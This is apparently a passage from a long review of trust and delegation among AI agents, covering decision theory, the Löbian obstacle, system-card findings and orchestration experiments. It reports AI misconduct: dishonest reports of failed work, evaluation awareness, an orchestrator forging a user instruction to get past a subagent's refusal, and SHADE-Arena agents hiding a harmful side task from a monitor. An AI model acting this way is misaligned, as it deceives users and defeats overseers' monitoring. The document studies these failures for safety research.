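Models also sometimes recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often this influenced their behavior in Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. An investigator with access to a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of how much the models' behavior changed or in which direction. If a model was more careful when it suspected a test, its test results would be too optimistic, but the published figures don't establish that this happened.

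### When imperfect alignment is good enough

If complete verification is impossible, an orchestrator has to decide whether to delegate to an agent it only partly trusts. People routinely do this when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out when such delegation is rational by weighing the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how close its values are to the principal's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options it has access to.

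They begin with a principal and an agent who have the same values and face the same problems. The principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when it totally trusts the agent. This means that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. In words, whenever the principal learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, the principal must come to expect at least t as well.

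In one of their examples, recast for an orchestrator, a fault has two possible causes that seem equally likely. Fixing the right one is worth 1 and fixing the wrong one is worth −1, so the orchestrator can expect 0 if it chooses alone. A subagent would assign a probability of 80% to the first cause if it were the true one, and 90% to the second if that were true. The subagent would therefore choose correctly in both cases, so delegating is worth 1.

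Universal delegation is extremely demanding when the agent's values can differ from the principal's. For any two acts, if the principal would prefer the first after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment and say that real agents rarely meet such conditions. No present subagent could plausibly be shown to meet them, so an orchestrator can't justify delegating every possible decision to one.

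A limited range of decisions is much easier to delegate. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. The principal considers the agent so underconfident that an estimate of 60% would make the principal certain of rain, and an estimate of 40% would make it certain of no rain. Whatever the ticket's price, the principal then expects delegating to be no worse than deciding alone. At 50 cents, the principal expects to gain nothing by deciding alone, but expects to gain 25 cents by delegating, because the agent buys only when it will rain. The two can still disagree about whether to buy. At 90 cents, the agent refuses the ticket even when its estimate is 60%, although the principal would buy if it knew that estimate.

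In the example, a principal that received the agent's stated probability instead of its decision could buy the 90-cent ticket and profit. This suggests that a subagent's evidence and confidence can be more useful to an orchestrator than its verdict, if the orchestrator knows how to interpret them.

Better information does not always make up for different values. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. On her own, Alice does best by always opening it, which earns an average of 2. Bob knows one value that is not in the box, so letting Bob decide would raise Alice's average to 2.33 if they shared the same goals. But Bob's payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, so Bob opens some boxes that Alice would want closed and leaves closed some that Alice would want opened. Delegating would therefore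 lower Alice's average to 1.92, so Alice should not do it.

To compare agents that face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues use a score

S = L − G

L is the expected size of the mistakes, which include both accepting a losing gamble and refusing a winning one. G is the expected gain from winning gambles that the agent accepts. A lower score is better, and the principal should delegate if

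S(agent, on the agent's problems) ≤ S(principal, on the principal's problems)

Suppose Alice has access to three boxes whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67, and opens the first two. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but also has access to two boxes that never lose, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, where lower is better, so Alice should delegate. Delegating raises her average payoff per problem from 0.67 to 1.90. Bob could charge a fee of up to about 1.2 per problem, a mild form of misalignment, and Alice would still come out ahead. The score differs slightly from average payoff because refusing a winning gamble both increases L and reduces G, which penalizes cautious agents more.

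These results fit some orchestrators fairly well. In Ruan and colleagues' design, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it can do almost nothing by itself, and even a mediocre subagent may be better than none. But what a subagent is able to do can also be a reason not to delegate to it. A subagent that can delete files can do much more harm than one that can only read them, so removing an unnecessary tool may reduce the risk more than choosing a slightly better-aligned model.

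The framework assumes that both parties assign probabilities and maximize expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true of neural networks. The score also covers only decisions to accept or refuse a single gamble. The main practical difficulty is supplying the score's inputs. A builder can estimate a subagent's accuracy from tasks with known answers, but estimating how far its values differ from the user's depends largely on the kind of behavioral test just shown to have limits.

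### Developers' evidence on false and unchecked reports

The best public evidence about these inputs comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards from 2026 suggest that models now admit failure much more often. Digital Applied, citing the June card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries after failed coding sessions as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 3.7%. Because these rates cover only failed sessions, an orchestrator whose subagents usually succeed would see fewer dishonest reports than the percentages suggest.

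Honest reporting by subagents can replace much of the checking an orchestrator would otherwise need. Suppose that in the earlier job with 20 parts, each of which fails 3% of the time, the orchestrator repairs every failure that a subagent admits. The whole job then succeeds about 67% of the time if subagents hide 65.2% of their failures, and about 97% of the time if they hide only 4.6%. The second success rate is higher than the rate with the check that catches 80% of errors.

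However, a subagent can admit only the failures it has noticed. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the same card's review of 886 internal sessions, lists six recurring failure patterns in Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A subagent that behaves this way may sincerely report success on work it never tested, so the 97% estimate is too optimistic for tasks where errors are hard to see.

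By September, Anthropic had found in tests that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more likely to follow system prompts that asked it to say something it knew was false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. On factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If an orchestrator can't tell which answers are wrong, the additional wrong ones are worse for it than an admission of ignorance.

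The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Most participants said they could not have completed the work in 16 hours without the model, but the card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only shallowly connected to the problem and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation. An orchestrator needs to judge relevance and novelty well when it decides which finding to pursue. If it asks many subagents for their most original result, it will tend to select the subagent that overrates its result the most.

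An orchestrator should also be able to resist a subagent's wrong conclusion. In Anthropic's test with four scripted scouts, Mythos 5 coped much better with a lying scout than Sonnet models did. The September card adds little to this result, and Anthropic says its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks. The card does report that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which could make it too trusting of reports from other Claude instances.

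In one incident in the card, an orchestrator tried to get around a subagent's correct refusal. A user had told Fable 5.1 only to "post". When Fable 5.1 asked a subagent to handle the review of a proposed code change, the subagent refused because a message from another agent did not amount to the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a second subagent with an instruction written as though it came from the user. In it, Fable 5.1 claimed that the user had personally written the review and its comments, and told the subagent not to ask for confirmation again. Separate permission software blocked the command. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It thought Fable 5.1 might be slightly more prone than Mythos 5 to misrepresent what users want when instructing subagents, though changes in Anthropic's safeguards and subagent instructions could explain the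 difference.

Before publishing the September card, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5, with subagents, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The instance reported that the draft was accurate and that it had only spot-checked the numbers, and it listed relevant observations the draft had left out. Anthropic's staff could judge each objection because they had the underlying records. They agreed with the broad conclusions and said they had left out two of the observations because describing them required an outside partner's permission.

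## Whether delegating to copies of oneself makes trust easier

An orchestrator's subagents often run on the same model as the orchestrator. Because they share its weights, they might also share its values, in which case the orchestrator could trust them as much as it trusts itself. Using one model throughout would then let a builder avoid much of the difficulty of judging reports.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent as having a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation, and counts the agent's memory as part of what it observes. Two instances of one model have the same policy, apart from some randomness in how they choose words, but the argument above leaves out that they apply it to different contexts.

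### Trusting an unpredictable agent

Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one can't predict. *Vingean reflection*, a page on LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would reason effectively.

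MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why such abstract reasoning is unavoidable. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A copy is no smarter than the orchestrator, but a similar limit applies. To predict what a copy will conclude from 50 documents, the orchestrator would have to read them itself, which would make the copy unnecessary.

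The standard theory of rational choice is little help here because, as MIRI points out, it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so could work out its future decisions in advance. Researchers therefore turned to agents that reason by formal proof, and found that these agents have particular trouble trusting copies of themselves.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted part of the agent can suggest another action if it supplies a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof in a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, and takes the default action if the proof is invalid.

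Suppose the suggestion is to hand over to a copy that uses the same theory T, and that the copy's default action is at least as good as the agent's own. The agent still has to prove that the copy will do no worse than its default. It can reason as follows, where □P means "T proves P":

1. From the copy's code, the agent can prove that the copy will either take its default action or find a proof that another action is at least as good.
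2. If the copy takes its default action, there is nothing more to show.
3. If the copy finds a proof, the agent knows □P, where P is the statement that the chosen action is at least as good as the default. It needs P itself.
4. To get from one to the other, the agent needs T to prove □P → P, meaning that if P is provable, then P is true. It does not know which action the copy will choose, so it needs this for every such statement.

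The last step looks harmless, since anyone who uses T presumably believes what it proves. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules it out. If T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. Demski and Garrabrant write this as

□(□P → P) → □P

To see why, take a sentence S that is equivalent in T to "if S is provable, then P":

S ↔ (□S → P)

Any theory with enough arithmetic contains such a sentence. The proof then has four steps:

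1. Since T proves S → (□S → P), it also proves □S → (□□S → □P).
2. A computer can check any proof mechanically, so T proves □S → □□S. Together with the first step, this gives □S → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. So T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T proves S. Since S now has a proof, T also proves □S, and the third step gives P.

The proof works for any P, so a theory that contains □P → P for every statement P proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Even if the agent trusts its copy only about which actions are at least as good as the default, T will prove that every action is, which would make the default the worst possible choice. Fallenstein and Soares use the term "Löbian obstacle" for the agent's inability to justify even an obviously safe handover.

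The obstacle disappears if the copy sends the proof, because the agent can then check it. The agent gets stuck only when it knows a proof exists, or will exist, but can't see it. An orchestrator is in a somewhat similar position when a subagent reports "I have verified this" without including the verification.

### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent more trust in its successors leads to the opposite failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually but does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step.

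The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that waiting is fine. At each later step it reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses ordinary mathematics escapes the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its future self's arguments are sound, so it can't justify waiting and takes its default action of pressing the button. A good theory of self-trust would have to remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

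This form of the paradox arises only if the agent's future is endless. If the agent knows which step is its last, it has to press the button then, because it has no later self to rely on. An orchestrator with a fixed budget also has a last step, but it may not know which step that is.

### Partial solutions

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed it in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one version to the next. T₀ is ordinary mathematics, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆. But after seven handovers, the latest successor uses T₀ and can't justify another handover.

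Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that certain statements are true if the next theory proves them, so the handovers can continue forever. These are statements such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t", where a computer could check the claim for any particular t. Fallenstein and Soares show that this limited trust is enough for an agent that values later rewards less than earlier ones, though the agent still has to move to a different theory at each step.

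This reverses the intuition about copies. For these agents, a weaker or slightly different successor is easier to trust than an exact copy. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes three situations that bring out the difficulty:

- In the imitation problem, an agent sees that a copy facing the same hard decision has chosen an action. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, yet it can't conclude that this action is safe, so it has to repeat the work.
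- In the notebook problem, an agent proves a statement, writes the result in a notebook, and reads it a week later. It knows that it must have had a proof, but it can't rely on the result without finding the proof again.
- In the "AI suicide" problem, an agent with a strict safety requirement wants to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes a design called model polymorphism, which solves the last problem. This design lets an agent trust an exact copy about future decisions, but not about the decision the agent faces now, so the imitation problem remains. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that an agent should act on "I have proved P" as if it were P, without adding P to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but not the imitation problem or the original obstacle.

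A commenter on the workshop summary thought agents should not just copy each other's choices. Suppose a reliable predictor tells an agent that it is about to take some action. If the agent infers that the action must be safe because it only ever takes safe actions, it will take the action, whatever it is. The commenter concluded that some particular version of the agent must have checked the action. The summary's author accepted this and specified that the copy must have decided on its own, without imitating another copy.

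### Whether this applies to language models

Language models don't decide what to trust by searching for proofs. An orchestrator can treat a copy's report as good evidence without believing that everything the copy concludes is true. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Even the 2015 paper that MIRI introduced calls it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, and it studies such agents because they seemed to be the best available model of abstract reasoning.

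Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problems may still matter to other kinds of agent. Formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and a system that needed very high confidence in its next version would probably use it. Using probabilities does not remove every difficulty either. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

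Proof-based checking has also become more practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that systems that can modify themselves be required to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth revisiting. This requirement avoids the obstacle for ordinary modifications, but the obstacle would return if the system replaced its proof checker. The system could prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but not that everything the checker accepts is true.

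A probabilistic agent still needs a positive reason to trust itself. Demski and colleagues define trust as not wanting to modify the other agent when given the chance, and they prove that certain agents that maximize expected value trust themselves in this sense without knowing exactly what they will do. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and that the agent can accurately estimate the value of its best future action before knowing what that action is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

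A newer attempt, the 2026 LessWrong post *what comes with cheap math*, builds on the same work on deference as Herrmann and colleagues' conditions for delegation. It applies that work to logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them by computing for longer. The author wants to know when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and acknowledges that the model has gaps, including that it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies.

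The Löbian obstacle therefore does not prevent a present-day orchestrator from trusting its copies. The procrastination paradox is a closer match because trust alone is enough to produce it. A coder may skip a test because it expects a reviewer to run it, while the reviewer assumes the coder already has. This is only an analogy, since the teams that failed this way had limited time and no formal argument for waiting. But the commenter's requirement that one identifiable instance do the checking applies to them directly.

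### How Claude models judge Claude's work

If copies trusted each other too readily, one might be too lenient when reviewing another's work. Anthropic tested this for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, because it uses Claude models to grade other Claude models and worried that they might collude, intentionally or not.

The models graded records of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable behavior such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another leading model, but a small Claude model that was not among the graders had written them all. A grader therefore could not favor its own work by recognizing its style.

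Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably better scores to records labeled as Claude's, especially when its system prompt included a reminder that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favored them in three of the four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and below 0.1 and not statistically significant for an early version of Mythos Preview. The more capable models were less biased here, but the trend may not be steady, since Anthropic's September card reported slight leniency in Mythos 5.1.

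A bias of 0.2 points would change the verdict only in borderline cases. The test only partly answers the question, because the label was "Claude" rather than "an exact copy of you", and grading a finished record is different from relying on a colleague during a task.

Another test in the April card shows that a model can catch a copy of itself misbehaving. In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the monitor. When the agent was also Opus 4.6, it completed the side task undetected in 0 to 3% of runs, depending on how much it reasoned, and never at the highest reasoning setting. At that setting, it attempted the side task in over 90% of runs, but it mentioned the side task nearly every time in its reasoning, which the monitor could read.

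Mythos Preview succeeded more often, in about 4 to 5% of runs, because its reasoning stayed on the main task. The monitor reported a copy of itself despite their shared weights, but the result depended on what the monitor could read. An orchestrator that receives a short summary has much less information.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A copy can be perfectly impartial and still miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose that in the earlier job with 20 essential parts, the checker has many of the worker's blind spots and catches only 30% of errors instead of 80%. The error rate for each part falls from 3% to 2.1%, and the chance of complete success is

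0.979²⁰ ≈ 0.65

The check adds 11 percentage points, rather than 35, to the 54% without one. This drop doesn't require an extreme overlap in errors. If the checker would have made five-eighths of the worker's errors itself, and it catches none of those but 80% of the rest, it catches 30% of the errors overall.

Adding more copies barely helps, since they all miss the shared errors. Even an unlimited number of them would catch only the other three-eighths. A weaker model that catches half of all errors, whatever their type, would do better than all the copies together:

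| Checker | Errors caught | Chance that all 20 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54% |
| One copy of the worker | 30% | 65% |
| An unlimited number of copies | 37.5% | 68% |
| A weaker model with different blind spots | 50% | 74% |
| A strong model with different blind spots | 80% | 89% |

The five-eighths figure is an assumption, and the true value will depend on the model and the task. Heng's experiments suggest that the overlap can be large. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the same false assumption about the hidden log entry in nearly every task, so a second copy would usually have confirmed the first one's answer. This case is unusual because no instance had access to the missing fact. It shows that copies tend to fill a gap with the same guess, but not how often they make the same mistake when they have the evidence.

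A builder can measure how much a checker's errors overlap with the worker's by planting known errors of the kind the worker tends to make and counting how many each candidate checker finds. A model from another developer is a reasonable first choice, though its errors may also overlap with the worker's because developers train on much of the same public text. *what comes with cheap math* used mostly Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 for a second opinion. Claude also had to state its theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Lean does not share a language model's blind spots, but it checks only the statement it is given, and several times there was a large gap between what Claude had claimed in English and what Lean had verified.

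### Same weights, different contexts

A copy shares the orchestrator's weights, so it has the same abilities and trained habits. An orchestrator that knew how it would handle an instruction itself would therefore have a good idea of how the copy would handle it. A copy is also unlikely to have a secret long-term goal that the orchestrator lacks.

Trust between copies is less reassuring for the user. Demski and colleagues distinguish trust between AI systems, which helps preserve whatever properties the first system has, from a person's trust in an AI system, which depends on whether those properties are good. If training has left a model inclined to overstate its success, every copy has that inclination, and an orchestrator may accept its subagents' exaggerated reports even though they work against the user.

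Identical values can also cause conflict when they refer to different things. Two people who each care only about their own career have the same kind of values, but both may want the same job. Similarly, a model trained to complete the task in its context will pursue a different task in each instance, as Anthropic's three copies did when they sabotaged each other.

Copies may fail to coordinate even when they want the same result. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10p dollars on average and pressing red 5(1 − p) dollars. Red is therefore better whenever p is below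 one-third, so an agent that expects its other self to press red will press red both times and receive $5 instead of $10.

That agent evaluates one situation at a time, and the two situations differ because it knows when it is on the second attempt. Demski and colleagues note that if the situations looked identical, it would press green every time, because it would be making a single choice for both. An orchestrator would only need to include a sentence in every copy's instructions saying which button to press.

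A copy that checks another copy's work should start with a fresh context. If it reads the worker's whole record, it also reads the reasoning that led to the mistake, and some models keep following their own past behavior, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it kept buying for profit after its goal had changed. But a reviewer that sees too little makes new mistakes. When Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 look through 1,000 Mythos Preview transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious cases. Sonnet had flagged two of them because it saw only part of a long transcript, and in one it had apparently mistaken the cut-off text for an incomplete submission.

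## Whether better scaffolds and trained orchestrators remove the failures

A builder who doesn't want to rely on trust between agents can change the system around them. The options include rules about which agents may give orders, ordinary software for scheduling, shared notes, separate checks, and an orchestrator trained for the job. Most of these remedies raise scores on hard tasks, but a team that finishes more tasks can still drop a condition the user cared about.

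### Rules about who may give orders

Developers now address authority between agents in their behavior specifications, the published statements of how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies its rules for dealing with people to teams of Claude instances. When Claude directs its own subagents, it acts as their operator (normally the business that builds on Claude), their user, or both. A subagent should therefore trust the directing Claude's instructions about as much as it would trust those of an employer or a member of the public.

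A subagent's messages to the orchestrator carry less authority than messages sent the other way. The orchestrator should treat a subagent's output like a search result or a shared document, and treat any instructions in it as information rather than orders. Agents that work for someone else, such as the other side in a negotiation, also have no authority over Claude. Askell and colleagues expect to add more detailed guidance on multi-agent settings.

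OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) arrives at a similar result by ranking instructions. Fixed root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Messages from tools or from the assistant itself have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. The orchestrator is therefore not bound by a subagent's report that arrives as a tool result, unless it has been given such authority. The authority of the orchestrator's instruction to a subagent depends on how the scaffold labels it. If the scaffold delivers it as a user message, it has a user's authority.

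OpenAI also asks the model not to let its own earlier messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. A model that always managed this would be much less prone to inherited drift. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the ranking comes with guidance on incomplete instructions, which says an agent should fill in the gaps itself while limiting side effects. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes it describes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern topics such as teenagers and false premises, not other agents.

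Models follow these rules often but not always. On tests that cover the whole Model Spec, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also found that models had become better at respecting the ranking. These results are not specific to orchestrators and subagents.

Even perfect compliance with the rules would leave a gap, because a subagent usually can't tell whether the orchestrator speaks for the user. An orchestrator legitimately acts for the user, so a forged instruction can look just like a real one. Fable 5.1 exploited this when it wrote a subagent an instruction in the user's name. The rules also protect an orchestrator from orders but not from false statements, such as a report that reads "Approved and filed" when that isn't true.

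### Schedules run by code and by a model

The orchestrator decides which agent works next and when the job is finished in a model-run schedule, while a fixed program makes these decisions in a code-run schedule. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared a model-run schedule with one in which software made the orchestrator wait. The comparison used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents must rebuild a program after receiving a working copy and its documentation, but not its code. Hidden tests compare the new program's behavior with the original's.

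The orchestrator and its four or five subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and no subagent received the full task. In the blocking version, the orchestrator had to wait until a subagent finished. In the asynchronous version, it could keep working and had to decide when to wait. With brief instructions, blocking teams took 3.5 times as long as a single agent and asynchronous teams took 1.4 times as long, but the asynchronous teams scored about 6 points lower. Their orchestrators often acted on partial results or ended the task while subagents were still working.

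This was an ordinary coordination failure, and longer instructions telling the orchestrator to collect every report first closed the gap in scores. Like Anthropic's four-part instruction, these instructions work only as far as the model follows them, whereas software that blocks until the reports arrive makes the orchestrator wait regardless.

Instructions about hierarchy had much less effect in Anthropic's tests, which gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Making one agent the chief executive and requiring the others to take assignments from it produced about the same results as only requiring the agents to form teams, and all the games were bad. The model made more difference than the hierarchy. A team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared program, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly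 by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted.

Some systems combine the two kinds of schedule. *Diviner* (2026) describes one that investigates faults in large computing infrastructure. A model chooses the questions, and fixed code checks each request against the available tools, the permissions and the remaining budget before any subagent starts. Each subagent gets one question, the relevant facts about the incident and a restricted set of tools. This is a sensible way to enforce limits that software can recognize, and Heng's teams kept to their command budget only when software enforced it. But the code will still approve a badly chosen question if the request passes these checks.

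### A shared ledger

A ledger is a written record that every agent in a team can use, such as a file with the plan, the findings and the work so far. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested a simple version on 100 hard programming problems. All the agents in a team were fresh instances of one model, and ordinary code ran the loop:

1. The orchestrator, called the manager, reads the problem and writes a short plan with three to six tasks.
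2. A subagent writes down the main difficulty, possible approaches and pitfalls.
3. The orchestrator updates the task list and either names the next task or declares the problem solved.
4. A new subagent does that task and rewrites both the solution and the shared notes.
5. Where the problem has sample tests that the software can run, it runs them and gives the result to the orchestrator. The loop then returns to step 3, for up to ten rounds.

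Gao and colleagues tried eleven model configurations. The next table shows the five with the most reliable comparison, based on five runs on a fixed service. Scores are percentages of problems solved, and the last column gives output tokens as a multiple of the number used by a single call.

| Model | Single call | With orchestrator and ledger | Gain | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 | 25.6 | 2.5× |
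| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 3.2× |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 84.2 | 93.0 | 8.8 | 2.0× |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8 | 88.0 | 7.2 | 2.9× |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 | 3.6 | 4.4× |

With an earlier version of the loop, Opus 5 went from 88 to 95 in a single run, and Kimi K3 stayed at 86.

Part of the benefit comes from keeping each call short. Working alone, Qwen3.8-27B hit the 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 attempts and produced no code in 35. The team solved 28 of those 35, which accounts for 5.6 points of the 25.6-point gain. In one attempt with a higher limit, the model repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens increased the single call's score only to 70.0, so the limit was not the main cause of its lower score.

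The comparison is less informative about teamwork than it looks in the table, because the baseline was one model call with no notes, second attempt or test results. A single agent that kept notes and ran the same tests might have gained much of the same benefit.

A ledger also preserves mistakes. In one problem, the brainstorming subagent found the method that had worked for the single call, rejected it as too error-prone, and chose a slower one, which another subagent then implemented with a bug. Gao and colleagues suggest starting some subagents from the original problem without the notes, so that the orchestrator has an independent attempt to compare.

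The problem statement has its own file in this system, so a condition stated there doesn't depend on an agent's summary. A condition that an agent discovers later is less secure, because each subagent rewrites all of the notes, which are limited to 8,000 characters. If a line had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

### Separate checking passes

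In Gao and colleagues' loop, the software continues if a sample test fails, even when the orchestrator has declared the problem solved. This works better than asking for a second opinion because it doesn't depend on an agent's judgment. But only 73 of the 100 problems had sample tests that the software could run, and a wrong program can pass a few samples. The orchestrator may then accept the wrong program, which can overwrite a correct earlier version.

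Checks can also have bugs. The benchmark's official grader had one that fed some programs the first line of their input over and over, so it marked correct programs as wrong. Before Gao and colleagues fixed this and some faulty answer keys, the orchestrator seemed to add only 2.8 points to Terra's score, compared with 7.2 afterward. An orchestrator that relied on the faulty grader would have sent back a lot of good work.

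Samway and colleagues tested a Sol orchestrator with subagents on the cheaper Luna model. When subagents were used only for checking, scores rose between two and four checkers and then leveled off. Subagents used for planning kept helping up to 16, the largest number tested. They explored the original program before coding began, so each could find information about its behavior that the orchestrator did not yet have, while additional checkers mostly repeated information it already had. This fits Heng's theorem, which implies that another reviewer can't supply a fact that nobody has observed. The best use of subagents depends on the task. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the program's outline, they were most useful for writing code.

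Letting running agents message each other did not raise scores either. In Samway and colleagues' tests, Sol and Terra teams scored about the same with direct messages as without them, and Luna teams lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. In Sol teams with detailed instructions, 84% of messages went to the orchestrator, which would have received the subagents' reports anyway. But group chat helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams catch more sepsis cases. The tasks and models were different, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a remedy by task scores alone. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate safety.

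### How the Conductor learns to delegate

The remedies discussed so far do not change the orchestrator's weights, but training can. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to direct larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, the number of the worker that should carry it out, and a list of earlier answers that the worker may read. For a programming problem, the Conductor might ask one model to devise an algorithm and then ask another to read that model's answer and implement it. Software runs the plan, and the last worker's output is the final answer.

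Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward r for a plan is

- 0 if the software can't read the plan;
- 0.5 if the plan runs but the final answer is wrong;
- 1 if the final answer is right.

The Conductor writes several plans for the same question, and training compares each with the rest of the group:

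Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of plan i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely. If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The two successful plans each get an advantage of about 0.9, the plan that earned 0.5 gets about −0.3, and the plan that earned 0 gets about −1.5.

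After 200 rounds of training on 960 problems, the Conductor had learned to use planners, ask for checks and match tasks to workers. It averaged 77.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, it scored 87.5, compared with 84.8 for the best worker. These models are old now, but the results show that a model can learn to delegate from very little feedback.

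The reward depends only on the plan's format and whether the final answer is right. If one of the two successful plans passed on all the user's conditions and the other left one out, both would get the same advantage. Cost, false statements along the way, and guessing by workers don't affect the reward either. The Conductor learned to ask for checks because they led to more right answers, so training doesn't teach it to check anything that doesn't affect the answer. This did little harm on mathematics and science questions, where a worker has few rules to break. It would matter more if the workers could delete files or send emails.

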